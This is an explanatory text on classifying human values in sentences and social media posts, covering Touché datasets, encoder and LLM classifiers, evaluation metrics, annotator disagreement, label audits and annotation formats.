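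For the 2024 dataset, more than 70 value scholars labelled 2,648 texts in nine languages. They marked the passages that referred to a value, chose from the 19 values, and recorded whether the passage attained or constrained each one. A leader for each language trained the annotators, discussed disagreements with them and settled on the final labels. Before this last step, agreement was 0.546 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It ranged from 0.367 for German to 0.696 for Greek. Kiesel and colleagues consider this agreement sufficient, though part of the disagreement may reflect legitimate differences between readers.

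About half of the sentences (48.8%) express no value, and only 6% express more than one. Societal security, the most common value, appears in 8.6% of sentences, and humility in about 0.2%. Annotators found values in 85.9% of the Hebrew sentences but only 30.4% of the French ones. The articles may differ that much, or the Hebrew team may have been more willing to label a sentence as expressing a value. A classifier trained on all the languages learns any differences in labelling along with any differences in the articles.

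### Labelling one sentence with three tools

The official guidelines for the 2024 dataset include the sentence "We should be happy and satisfied with what we have." Its label is humility (attained), because it urges people to be content with their situation. The sentence contains neither "humble" nor "modest", so it is a useful test of the three main kinds of tool.

A *dictionary* is a list of words for each value. The Personal Values Dictionary, for example, covers Schwartz's ten values. A program looks up every word of the text and counts the matches for each value, usually as a share of all words. A list with "humble" and "modest" would miss a sentence that expresses humility in other words, and a list with "happy" under hedonism would mislabel a sentence that uses "happy" while expressing a different value. Dictionaries are cheap, transparent and repeatable, and some of their errors cancel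 out on long texts, but a single sentence contains few words to match.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, tested whether word lists could help a stronger classifier. Adding lists of psychological and moral words, recent context or topics raised macro-F1 by at most 0.005 on average, no more than the variation between training runs. This result doesn't show how well a dictionary works alone. The test may also have put word lists at a disadvantage, because about 86% of the sentences were machine translations into English.

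An *encoder* is a language model that turns text into numbers instead of writing a reply. To fine-tune one, researchers add an output for each of the 19 values and train it on labelled sentences until the outputs for the correct values are high and the rest are low. Each output is a separate probability, so a sentence can receive several labels or none. A fine-tuned encoder can learn that calls for contentment express humility without relying on any particular word. But the training data contain only about a hundred examples of humility, so the encoder might give our sentence a probability of only 0.2 for humility. This is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the program would not assign the label.

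A *prompted language model* needs no labelled examples. The prompt contains the 19 values with their definitions, the sentence, and an instruction to list the values present or reply "NONE". How well this works depends partly on the definitions. A common short definition of humility, "recognizing one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things", doesn't closely match our sentence. Touché's longer description includes being satisfied with the situation and not asking for more, which nearly paraphrases our sentence.

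The results of the 2024 competition fit this account. The winning encoder had an F1 of 0.00 for humility, while GPT-4o (2024), the only prompted model described among the entries, scored highest, at 0.15. But the test set has only 30 humility sentences, so a few answers could reverse the order.

### Setting thresholds and testing on new documents

An encoder trained on few examples of a value rarely gives it a high probability, so a cut-off of 0.5 misses most cases. Researchers can instead try many cut-offs on a separate set of labelled documents, the validation set, and keep the one with the highest F1. In Yeste and Rosso's study, this alone raised the macro-F1 of the encoder DeBERTa-base from 0.282 to 0.315. Averaging the probabilities of several encoders brought it to 0.332.

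The classifier used one threshold for all 19 values. Separate thresholds make sense in principle, because a cut-off that suits societal security may be far too strict for face. But the validation set contains only about 30 humility sentences, and a threshold chosen on so few could reflect chance more than the classifier's performance. A sensible compromise is to set separate thresholds for the common values and a shared one for the rarest.

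Another method is to check first whether a sentence expresses any value, and to look for particular values only if it does. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) examines a related approach that starts with Schwartz's four broad groups. Yeste and Rosso found no benefit from checking for any value first, because sentences that the first step missed were never checked for particular values. Half of the sentences express a value, so always answering yes would give an F1 of 0.67, and their first step scored only about 0.73.

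The final test has to use whole documents that the classifier has never processed. If sentences from one article were in both the training and test sets, the classifier could score well by memorising the article's topic. The organisers therefore split the 2024 data by document, with about 60% of the sentences for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

The test set should also contain each value about as often as real text does. In *Eric Fromm at Touché*, Mishra and Morren (2024) developed their prompts on samples where about half of the sentences expressed the value in question. GPT-3.5 (2022), given a few examples and asked about one value at a time, scored 0.63 on these samples but 0.23 on the official test set. Mishra and Morren suggest that the values and words were distributed differently in the two sets.

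The difference in frequency is enough to cause such a drop. Suppose a classifier finds 70% of the sentences that express a value and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If half of the sentences express the value, precision is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.20), or 0.78, and F1 is 0.74. If only 3% do, the false alarms greatly outnumber the correct labels:

precision = (0.03 × 0.70) / (0.03 × 0.70 + 0.97 × 0.20) = 0.10.

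F1 falls to 0.17, although the classifier is no better or worse at judging any given sentence.

### Reading a low macro-F1

Nine teams entered the 2024 competition. Legkas, Christodoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Hierocles of Alexandria at Touché*, won with a multilingual encoder trained on several related tasks. They were the only team to use the order of the sentences in a text. Their encoder scored 0.39, compared with 0.24 for BERT, a simple encoder, and 0.06 for random guessing. The best score for telling attained from constrained values was 0.83, but that task only requires choosing between two options for a value already known to be present.

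A macro-F1 of 0.39 doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier is poor at finding every value. Consider a hypothetical classifier for 19 values, five common and fourteen rare:

| | Five common values | Fourteen rare values |
|---|---|---|
| True cases of each value | 800 | 50 |
| Found | 640 | 10 |
| False alarms | 160 | 40 |
| F1 for each value | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Macro-F1 is (5 × 0.8 + 14 × 0.2)/19, or 0.36. But the classifier finds 80% of the cases of each common value, and those five values account for 4,000 of the 4,700 true labels. Micro-F1, which pools the counts for all values, is 0.71. A researcher tracking only the common values could use this classifier with some confidence.

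Rare values lower the average F1, but real classifiers also do poorly on common values. The winner's F1 for societal security, the most common value, was only 0.49. A classifier with that score might find half of the relevant sentences and be wrong about half of those it flags.

Small differences between published averages need careful interpretation. The plain mean of the winner's 19 scores is 0.36, so Touché presumably calculated its 0.39 differently, perhaps by averaging precision and recall before combining them. Yeste and Rosso's 0.332 is probably not a record. They describe about 0.28 as the best official result on the English version, but Touché's results include entries from the winning team that scored 0.37 using RoBERTa and DeBERTa, encoders built for English.

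### Adding context, size and definitions

In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) used the 2024 sentences to test three ways of improving a classifier: giving it more of the document, using a larger model, and adding notes about the values. They wrote 58 short notes with definitions, labelling advice and contrasts between neighbouring values. For each input, a search program picked the two notes closest to it in meaning and added them to the text.

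They fine-tuned two encoders and prompted three language models without training them on the task. The target was always one sentence. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Model | Sentence only | Whole document | Whole document and two notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 base (2023), 0.18 billion parameters | 0.260 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| DeBERTa-v3 large (2023), 0.44 billion | 0.242 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
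| Gemma 3 (2025), 12 billion | 0.198 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen 2.5 (2024), 72 billion | 0.215 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral Large (2024), 123 billion | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

Providing the whole document as context raised the scores of both encoders and lowered those of all three language models, most of all Qwen's. An encoder can learn from examples which parts of a document matter, while a prompted model may label the sentence with values that appear elsewhere in the text. Model size made little difference, and the larger encoder did worse than the smaller one. The best score for any language model was 0.241.

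The notes improved every model, but for different reasons. Yeste and Rosso checked this by replacing the two chosen notes with two random ones. With whole documents, random notes raised the smaller encoder's score from 0.285 to 0.311, almost as much as relevant notes. The same notes recur throughout training, so the encoder seems to learn from them what the labels mean. For Gemma, random notes made almost no difference, while relevant ones raised the score by about 0.02. Its prompt already contained the definitions, so only notes relevant to the sentence helped.

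One article shows that context and notes can improve a classifier's labels or make them worse. A minister argues that the country needs immigration to sustain its standard of living. The smaller encoder chose benevolence when given only this sentence, but correctly chose societal security when also given the document and notes on that value. Later in the article, a commissioner admits that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. The encoder chose the correct label, conformity to rules, without the notes, but wrongly added societal security with them.

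Giving the smaller encoder the whole document instead of the sentence changed its set of labels for 52.8% of sentences. Of these changed sets, 25% went from wrong to exactly right, 18% went from exactly right to wrong, and the rest were wrong both times. An improvement of 0.025 in macro-F1 can therefore come with thousands of changed labels, which matters if a researcher has already drawn conclusions from the old ones.

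The encoders learned from 44,758 labelled sentences from the same collection, while the language models were given none, so the comparison does not show that encoders are better at this task in general. Yeste and Rosso describe the language models' scores as a minimum, since examples in the prompt or step-by-step reasoning might raise them. The three models all predate 2026, so stronger recent models could do considerably better.

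### Which values classifiers miss

Frequency explains only part of the difference in F1 between values. For ten of the values, the table gives the number of test sentences, the F1 of the competition's winning system, and the best F1 among the systems in Yeste and Rosso's study of context.

| Value | Test sentences | 2024 winner | Best in Yeste and Rosso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature | 293 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
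| Conformity: rules | 911 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Security: societal | 1,151 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Tradition | 196 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Achievement | 911 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Self-direction: action | 512 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Universalism: tolerance | 171 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 195 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Self-direction: thought | 171 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Humility | 30 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Tradition and interpersonal conformity (the wish not to upset others) are almost equally rare, yet classifiers find tradition far more reliably. Nature is also easier to detect than societal security, even though it has only about a quarter as many examples. Sentences about nature and tradition tend to share a subject, such as pollution or religion, which a classifier can learn to recognise, whereas tact and independent thinking can appear in a sentence about anything.

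If a newspaper's articles seem to contain plenty of concern for nature and almost no humility, part of that difference comes from the classifier. A researcher can estimate how many cases of each value the classifier missed by having people label a sample of the articles.

### Narrowing the list before asking a language model

A prompt that defines every value is long, and language models may miss definitions in the middle of it. In *EAVIT*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) first used a small model, Llama 2 13B (2023), to shorten the list of values. They fine-tuned it on labelled arguments, with a short explanation for each label. GPT-4o-mini (2024) generated the explanations and about 8,000 extra training arguments, many of them for rare values.

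The small model labels each argument five times, with some randomness. Zhu and colleagues accept the values it assigns in nearly every run and reject those it almost never assigns. They send the uncertain values, 3.3 out of 20 on average, to a larger model, with definitions of only those values.

One of their examples is an argument for banning human cloning because identical people "all acting the same" would cause problems. The argument implies societal security without mentioning danger or order. If the small model named societal security in three of five runs, the larger model would only have to decide whether the argument was about protecting society, not whether it was about hedonism or achievement.

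On the 2023 arguments, the small model alone had an F1 of 0.57, and GPT-4o (2024) alone had 0.52 when given all 20 definitions at once. Together they reached 0.69, compared with 0.56 for the winner of the 2023 competition. Combining them also shortened the prompts from 2,400 tokens per argument to about 450. Having GPT-4o consider one value at a time and reason before answering raised its own score only to 0.58 and took about 3,600 tokens.

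The method probably works because the two models make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. Zhu and colleagues tested it on arguments, not on the sentences from the 2024 competition, so its score is not comparable with the 0.39 from that competition. The reason given in an argument often points to a value, while a sentence from a news report may only state a fact.

### Using strength labels to rank a social media feed

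For some uses, it isn't enough to know that a value is present. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, reordered people's feeds on the social network X according to the values that each person wanted to see. GPT-4o rated every post on the 19 values, from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed). Each user had a weight for every value, from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). A post's score is the sum of its ratings multiplied by the user's weights:

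score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉.

Take a user who gives tradition a weight of 1, personal security 0.25 and stimulation −0.5, and three invented posts:

| Post | Ratings | Score with strength | Score with presence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family cooks its grandparents' recipes | Tradition 5 | 5 | 1 |
| A warning about burglaries nearby | Personal security 6 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Skydivers in folk costume | Tradition 3, stimulation 6 | 0 | 0.5 |

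The post about the skydivers ranks last with strength labels, because it is much more about excitement than custom, but it ranks above the burglary warning with presence labels.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used 4,562 posts that at least four people had rated for Epstein and colleagues' study. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, while one person's differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07. This is good evidence that the ratings are usable, but the comparison slightly favors the model. GPT-4o was compared with the average of all the raters, which is steadier than the average used to judge each person, because that one left out the person's own rating. A model that avoids extreme ratings also tends to be close to the average, even if it misses the posts where a value is strongest.

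Two experiments tested more directly whether users can notice the difference. In the first, 141 people compared their ordinary feed with a version ranked by a single value that they had rated highly on the 57-item PVQ. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was 100% for nature but only 47.1% for interpersonal conformity, which is also one of the values that classifiers identify least reliably in news sentences. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights with sliders. Recognition became harder as they adjusted more values at once, but the difficulty eventually levelled off.

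The rating scale cannot record opposition to a value. A post that mocks a family's recipes would get a 0 for tradition, the same as a weather report, so even a user who gave tradition the highest possible weight could not rank the mocking post below the weather report. Ranking it lower would require negative ratings for posts that attack a value, so the labels would need to record stance as well as strength.

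## Checking whether the labels on a text are right

In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' experiments, most users noticed when a value had shaped their feed. That is good evidence for the labels as a group, but it doesn't show whether the label on a particular post is right. Researchers judge that by whether other readers agree with the label, whether it follows the theory's definitions, or whether the people who endorse the text hold the value.

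### Applying the three standards to one post

Suppose a post describes a woman who gives her lunch to a homeless stranger every Friday, and a program labels it "benevolence".

| Standard | How to check | Likely result for this post |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other readers | Ask several people which value the post expresses | Right, because the act is benevolent in the everyday sense |
| Agreement with the theory | Ask someone who knows Schwartz's definitions | Wrong, because benevolence covers people close to oneself and help for strangers is universalism |
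| A link to the values of people who endorse the text | Ask many people whether they would do the same, and compare their answers with their questionnaire scores | No link, because nearly everyone approves of the act |

Each standard suits a different purpose. Someone who ranks a social media feed needs labels that its users will recognise. Someone who compares labelled text with PVQ scores needs labels that follow the theory, because otherwise "benevolence" will mean one thing in the text and another in the questionnaire. Endorsement matters to a researcher who wants to use the texts as questionnaire items.

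Raters' endorsement of a text can also suggest a different label from the obvious one. One answer in Han and colleagues' *Value Portrait* describes love as emotional connection, shared experience and constant nurturing. Most readers would probably label this benevolence, which fits the theory because the answer concerns care for someone close. However, raters who valued benevolence more tended to find the answer less like their own thoughts (a correlation of −0.31), and those who valued power more tended to find it more like theirs (0.33). With so few raters per answer, both correlations could be due to chance. Even a reliable correlation would only describe the people who like the answer, and would not make it a text about power.

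### How far readers agree about social media posts

Epstein and colleagues tested the first standard on posts from real feeds. In May 2024, 281 people in the United States let a browser extension download posts from their feeds on X. GPT-4o (2024) removed posts that were hard to understand or unsuitable to show. It also helped pick posts that seemed to express each of the nineteen values, because a random sample would have contained few examples of the rare values.

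The 1,079 raters first practised on four posts with obvious values and had to judge at least two of four test posts correctly. They then judged 30 posts each, rating the strength of each value from 0 to 6. This produced 32,370 sets of ratings for the 5,211 posts, and a typical post had six raters.

Epstein and colleagues compared two readers of the same post by calculating the rank correlation between the readers' ratings of the nineteen values. They compared readers with GPT-4o in the same way.

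| What they compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without adaptation | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| The fine-tuned model, personalised | 0.334 |

The fine-tuned model learned from the average ratings of 600 posts on which readers agreed unusually well. It then matched individual readers about as closely as the average of eight or more other people did. An average cancels out individual quirks, so it tends to be closer to any given reader than another single reader is. Because the model had learned to predict averages, its close match doesn't mean that it understands posts better than a person does.

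For the personalised version, each participant answered 25 extra questions, each asking how strongly a given post reflected a given value. Epstein and colleagues chose the questions from a trial in which 51 people rated the same 30 posts, picking cases that captured the main ways readers differed. For each value, they trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict a person's rating from those 25 answers and the fine-tuned model's predictions.

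### Ratings that are mostly zero

Epstein and colleagues warn that correlation understates agreement between readers when most ratings are zero, so a correlation of 0.2 need not mean that readers almost completely disagree. Suppose one reader gives a post 1 for tradition and 0 for the other eighteen values, while another gives it 1 for caring and 0 for the rest. They agree that seventeen values are absent, yet their correlation is −1/18, or about −0.06. If both readers give 0 to everything, they agree perfectly, but their correlation is undefined because the ratings don't vary. The analysis leaves such pairs out. Epstein and colleagues therefore use 0.201 as a baseline for comparing methods, not as an absolute measure of how much people agree.

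The rating form made zeros more common. Readers first marked the broad groups of values that a post expressed, then rated the narrower values only within those groups. Anyone who did not mark self-transcendence automatically gave 0 to caring, tolerance and nature, so one difference between readers over a broad group could produce several over the narrower values.

Measures that count shared zeros as agreement have the opposite problem. The fine-tuned model's ratings were 0.76 points from the average human rating, compared with 1.11 for a single person. Its lowest error for any value was 0.40, on personal security. But readers rarely saw personal security in a post. Their average rating for it was about 0.2 on posts that GPT-4o had not flagged for that value and 0.6 on posts that GPT-4o had flagged, so a program that always answered 0 would probably have done better than the model.

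Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also report the root mean squared error, which penalises large errors more heavily. It was 1.45 for GPT-4o and 1.74 for a single person. This measure can also favour a cautious labeller, so a separate check of the posts that people rated highly is useful.

Yes-or-no labels have the same weakness. Two labellers who each said yes at random a tenth of the time would agree on 82% of labels (0.9² + 0.1²). In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), GPT-4o and a Gemini model labelled which of Schwartz's ten values the morals of stories expressed, and they agreed on 85.3% of the labels. But GPT-4o assigned no value to 35.9% of the morals that people had written, compared with 4.8% for Gemini. The two models ranked the values similarly by how often they appeared (a correlation of 0.87), so they may differ mainly in how much evidence they require to assign a value. A researcher's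 estimate of how many morals express any value could therefore depend heavily on which model they used.

### Mistakes or different readings

Even after allowing for the statistic, Epstein and colleagues' readers often disagreed. One explanation is that they made mistakes, through haste or because they misunderstood a definition. On this view each post has a correct rating, and averaging over more readers gets closer to it. If r is the correlation between two readers, the reliability of the average of k readers is roughly

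kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.2, the average of six readers has a reliability of 0.6, and reaching 0.8 takes 16 readers. These estimates may be optimistic, because an r of 0.2 also implies that one reader should correlate at about 0.33 with the average of five others, and the measured correlation was only 0.26. The gap may be partly due to Epstein and colleagues rounding the averages.

The other explanation is that readers can reasonably interpret the same post differently. One post in the study warned of a strong solar storm. One reader saw care for others in it, explaining that the writer was sharing useful information. Another thought of the northern lights and the beauty of the earth, which suggested humility and a love of nature. In a post about a football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher, one reader focused on gratitude to the people who help us, and the other on the player's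 success.

How useful a majority label is depends on which explanation is right. Suppose that 60% of readers label the post about the player "caring" and 40% label it "achievement". If "caring" is correct and each reader independently has a 60% chance of seeing this, the majority of 101 readers will be right about 98% of the time. If the 40% really see a story about success, asking more people will only give a more precise estimate of the split. Two in five readers will still disagree with the majority label, and a classifier trained on it won't learn their reading.

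The correlation between readers cannot show whether they disagree because of mistakes or firm personal opinions, since both lower it. The direct test is to have the same people rate the same posts again a few weeks later. If their new ratings match their own earlier ones no better than they match a stranger's, the differences are mostly mistakes. The study did not include this test, but it offers some indirect evidence.

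For eight of the nineteen values, how strongly people held the value predicted how likely they were to see it in a post: the two power values, achievement, the two kinds of self-direction, stimulation, and the two kinds of security. Chance would produce about one such result in nineteen tests, so some readers probably project their own priorities onto what they read. Republicans were also more likely than others to see hedonism, self-direction, stimulation, humility and nature.

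However, projection does not explain the largest disagreements. Individual ratings were furthest from the average for caring, humility and dependability, and none of these is among the eight. People may disagree about caring because a post gives few clues about how close the people in it are, and about humility because the definition is vague. GPT-4o's labels for humility also seem unreliable. For the other eighteen values, human ratings were clearly higher on the posts GPT-4o had flagged than on the others, but for humility the two averages were 1.43 and 1.35, a difference that could be due to chance.

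The gain from personalisation (0.294 to 0.334) also suggests that readers differ consistently, since a person's answers to other questions could not help predict random mistakes. But the gain is small, and some of it may come from extra training data, because the random forests learned from ratings of 3,000 posts and the fine-tuned model from only 600. A better comparison would use random forests trained on the same 3,000 posts without the 25 answers.

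Disagreement also depends on the text. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) used the individual labels behind the 2023 collection of arguments. One argument favours a multi-party system because it would bring forward fresh ideas. One annotator labelled it universalism, perhaps because such a system gives everyone an equal chance, and another labelled it achievement and personal security. Homayounirad and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B (2024) to predict which arguments would divide four of the annotators on eight common values. Its average F1 was 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing.

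Disagreements caused by slips of attention would not be so predictable, because such slips could happen on any text. But people may label an ambiguous sentence differently because they are guessing, not only because they hold different opinions, so this result doesn't show that the annotators would stand by their labels. When Homayounirad and colleagues instead trained models to imitate each annotator and looked for differences between the predictions, the best F1 was only 0.36. It seems easier to identify ambiguous texts than to predict how particular people will read them.

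The evidence therefore suggests that raters disagree partly because some make mistakes and partly because they really do read the text differently, in unknown proportions. A majority label is useful for estimating how a typical reader would take a text, or for comparing large groups of texts, but it is a poor basis for telling an individual reader that they are wrong. If the researcher keeps the separate ratings, others can calculate a majority later and can also see the minority's reading, which can't be recovered from the majority label alone.

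Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group the separate ratings by the values behind them and train a model to predict how each group would judge a text. They also train it to keep its probabilities accurate within each group, because a model can be right on average and still make large errors about a minority.

### Approving a label and choosing one

How well a label seems to match people's judgement depends heavily on what the researcher asks them. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, collected 1,000 short Russian texts that two language models had labelled with the same value. Two people then read each text, without seeing the label, and chose one of Schwartz's ten values. The same choices give four quite different figures:

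| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one reader chose the models' label | 95.0% |
| A single reader's choice matched the models' label | 78.1% |
| The two readers chose the same value as each other | 62.4% |
| Both readers chose the models' label | 61.1% |

A report that gave only the first figure would make the labels look almost perfect. Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two readers for chance:

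κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With ten equally common values, two people would agree by chance about 10% of the time, so an observed agreement of 62.4% gives a kappa of (0.624 − 0.10)/0.90, or 0.58. This probably overstates agreement on ordinary text, because the readers saw mostly clear cases. The two models had agreed on only about a third of the 43,165 texts that both had labelled, and Chetvergov and colleagues kept the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value.

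Showing people a label and asking whether it fits is easier still. In *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), 12 people checked a model's value labels for moral dilemmas, including 60 labelled with Schwartz's values, and approved 83.5% of the Schwartz labels. Psychologists who checked the labels GPT-4o-mini (2024) produced for Parappan and Henao agreed with 95% of them. High approval is encouraging, but people may accept a plausible label they would never have chosen. The post about the family who cook their grandparents' recipes could pass with either "tradition" or "benevolence". A tester can measure this leniency by mixing in deliberately wrong labels from neighbouring values. If people approve 95% of the model's labels and 70% of the wrong ones, the 95% is weak evidence that the model's labels are right.

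Even experts can disagree about which values a text expresses. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026), six experts in ethnographic analysis, including anthropologists and economists, each identified the main values in 12 two-hour interviews with people in China. Their agreement was only 0.389 on Krippendorff's alpha, partly because they had to pick the most prominent values in a long conversation from a list of 58, which the researchers then reduced to Schwartz's ten. They were also experts in interpreting interviews, not necessarily in Schwartz's theory. The study used the experts' majority vote as the correct answer, so some of a model's "errors" may be readings that one or two experts shared. All four models chose security more often than the experts did, but we can't tell from the vote whether the models were biased towards security or correctly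 identified it where the experts missed it.

Expert judgement is most useful where the theory draws a clear line, as it does between benevolence and universalism. Across 20 models, Chetvergov and colleagues found that 29.5% of answers to universalism texts were "benevolence", but only 2.9% of answers to benevolence texts were "universalism". Because the errors run mostly in one direction, they don't cancel out in a count of values, and a collection labelled by such models would appear to contain more care for friends and family, and less concern for everyone else, than it really does. Some of the models may have used "benevolence" in its everyday sense, since the prompt named the ten values without defining them, while the human readers had a guide with definitions and examples.

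### Testing labels against the people who agree with a text

Very few labels in ValueNet and FULCRA met the endorsement standard when Han and colleagues audited the two datasets. They took 20 random items from each dataset. Forty people responded to each item and filled in the PVQ. For ValueNet, participants answered yes or no to whether they would do or say what the item described. For FULCRA, they rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to reply as a character called Bob did in a conversation with an AI.

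A label passed if the responses had a significant correlation above 0.3 with the value it named. One ValueNet label (5%) and two FULCRA labels (10%) passed.

The samples are too small for precise percentages. With 20 items, the 95% intervals run from about 1% to 24% for ValueNet and from 3% to 30% for FULCRA. The number of raters is a bigger limitation. With 40 people, a label whose true correlation was 0.3 would reach significance slightly less than half the time, so many good items would fail by chance.

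The audit also provides little evidence for alternative labels. Nine ValueNet items and 11 FULCRA items correlated significantly with at least one value. But each item was tested against ten values, and if those tests were independent, about eight items in 20 would have at least one significant correlation by chance.

Even a much larger audit would leave a problem with the inference. Take an item such as "I helped my friend move house". It plainly expresses benevolence, and nearly everyone would say yes to it. Suppose that 20 of the 40 raters prize benevolence more than the other 20 do, and that only one person says no, from the group that prizes it less. This is the best possible result for the label with a single refusal, but the correlation is only 0.16. In general, if m people refuse and all of them belong to that group, the correlation is

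√(m / (40 − m)).

The item's correlation passes 0.3 only when at least four people refuse, and it can't be calculated if nobody refuses. The item fails because everyone endorses it, even though the label describes it correctly.

An item can express a value without distinguishing people who hold it strongly from those who don't. Schwartz's theory predicts that this is common, because people approve of most values and differ mainly in which they put first. To distinguish them, an item has to involve giving up something else they value, as in "I turned down a promotion to have more time for my parents". People who put achievement first would be less likely to agree with it.

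One ValueNet label looks wrong by ordinary standards. The dataset connects "I bought her gifts from Amazon Prime" with universalism, but a present for one person has little to do with the welfare of all, and people who valued universalism were less likely to say yes to the sentence. The label could still be right if it only marks which value a sentence is relevant to, and if people who care about the environment or working conditions avoid Amazon. It would then also need to record a stance to show that the purchase goes against universalism.

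To find out how many of the labels are wrong, Han and colleagues would have had to ask readers or experts what the same 40 items express.

### A checklist for auditing a labelled dataset

1. Decide what the labels are for, and choose the standard to match. Use typical readers for a feed, people trained in the theory for a comparison with the PVQ, and endorsement only for questionnaire items.
2. Draw a random sample for each value, and include texts labelled as having no value, since missed values can only turn up there. With 100 texts per value, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of about eight points either way. With 20 texts, it is about 18 points.
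3. Give the readers definitions and rules for telling neighbouring values apart. Check that any model whose labels are under test had them too.
4. Have at least two people label each text without seeing the existing label. If there is only time to ask whether a label fits, mix in some wrong ones and report how many the readers accepted.
5. Report agreement for each value separately, with a correction for chance. Also report how often each labeller found no value, and how the analysis treated texts that everyone rated zero.
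6. Count errors by direction. If "universalism" often becomes "benevolence" but seldom the reverse, totals for both values will be wrong even when overall accuracy is high.
7. Ask some readers to label the same texts again after a few weeks. If their own two sets of labels disagree, improve the instructions or add readers. If the sets agree but readers differ from one another, keep the different readings.
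8. Publish every reader's labels alongside the majority label, and collect the readers' own value scores if possible, so that others can check whether people who prize a value see it more often.
9. Before testing labels by endorsement, check that people's responses to each text vary. Recruit enough of them as well: detecting a true correlation of 0.2 four times out of five takes about 190 people per text.

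## Choosing between one label, several labels and a structured profile

Every label in a dataset can pass such an audit and still leave out much of what a passage expresses. Take a letter to an imaginary local newspaper:

> The curfew has made our town safer, and the council should keep it. But it is a real loss that adults can no longer decide for themselves when to go out.

The writer defends societal security and regrets a loss of self-direction in action, the freedom to decide what one does. A researcher could record this in at least five ways.

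| Record | Entry for the letter | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One label | Societal security | The regret. A letter that never mentioned freedom would get the same entry |
| Several labels | Societal security; self-direction (action) | Which value the curfew serves and which it harms |
| Labels with stance | Societal security, attained; self-direction (action), constrained | Which value the writer puts first |
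| Strength of every value, from 0 to 6 | Societal security 5; self-direction (action) 4; the other seventeen 0 | Whether the curfew helps or harms each value, and which one the writer would give up |
| Ranking | Societal security first; self-direction (action) second; the rest tied | How close the top two are, and whether the tied values are absent or just unimportant |

Stance labels come close to describing the letter, but they would also fit a letter with the opposite conclusion. A second writer might agree that the town is safer and regret the same loss, but conclude that the council should end the curfew. Annotators would still label security as attained and self-direction as constrained, and could give each value the same strength as in the first letter. Only the ranking would differ, and only if annotators rank the values by what the writer chooses and not by how much space each value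 gets.

Ranking the values in a passage is also a problem, because most passages don't compare values. For example, a report that burglaries have fallen expresses security but doesn't weigh it against any other value, so an annotator who had to rank nineteen values in it would be inventing most of the order.

The fullest option is a structured profile, which lists the values present, the stance and strength of each, and which value prevails if the passage makes a choice. A researcher can reduce a profile to one label later but can't recover the profile from that label. The drawback is that a profile takes longer to annotate. Homayounirad and colleagues report that annotators of an early collection of arguments spent an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each argument just marking which values were present. With three annotators, that is eight minutes of work per argument, and judging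 stance and strength would take more time.

How much detail to record depends on the question. Labels showing which values are present are enough to measure how often a newspaper brings up security, but finding out whether it would trade freedom for security also requires recording which value takes priority when the two conflict.

### The case against single labels

The usual argument against giving each passage one value has four premises:

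1. A passage can express several values.
2. Some values conflict, and people write about the conflict.
3. The importance of a value is relative to that of other values.
4. Neighbouring values shade into one another.

It concludes that a single label misrepresents many passages.

A passage can express several values. One argument in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* opposes ending economic sanctions because they "provide security and ensure that citizens are treated fairly". It is labelled with both societal security and universalism (concern), and there is no good reason to drop either. Five of the paper's six example arguments have two labels, but the researchers picked all six to illustrate one value, so they are not a fair sample.

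When values conflict, the loss is systematic, and neither a single label nor several unranked labels are adequate for studying the debate. For example, sixty letters might favour the curfew and forty oppose it, with every writer mentioning both safety and freedom. If annotators label each letter only with the value its writer puts first, they count sixty for security and forty for self-direction, which hides the fact that every writer can see what the other side cares about. If they give each letter both labels without ranking them, they count a hundred for each value, which hides the disagreement.

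The importance of a value is relative to that of other values, which counts against several unordered labels as well as a single label. The 2023 dataset's paper gives the example of whether having privacy should matter more than having a safe country. Two unordered labels don't show which value ranks higher, while a single label for the dominant value at least records which came first. A researcher who wants to measure priorities therefore has more reason to rank the labels or mark the dominant one than simply to add more.

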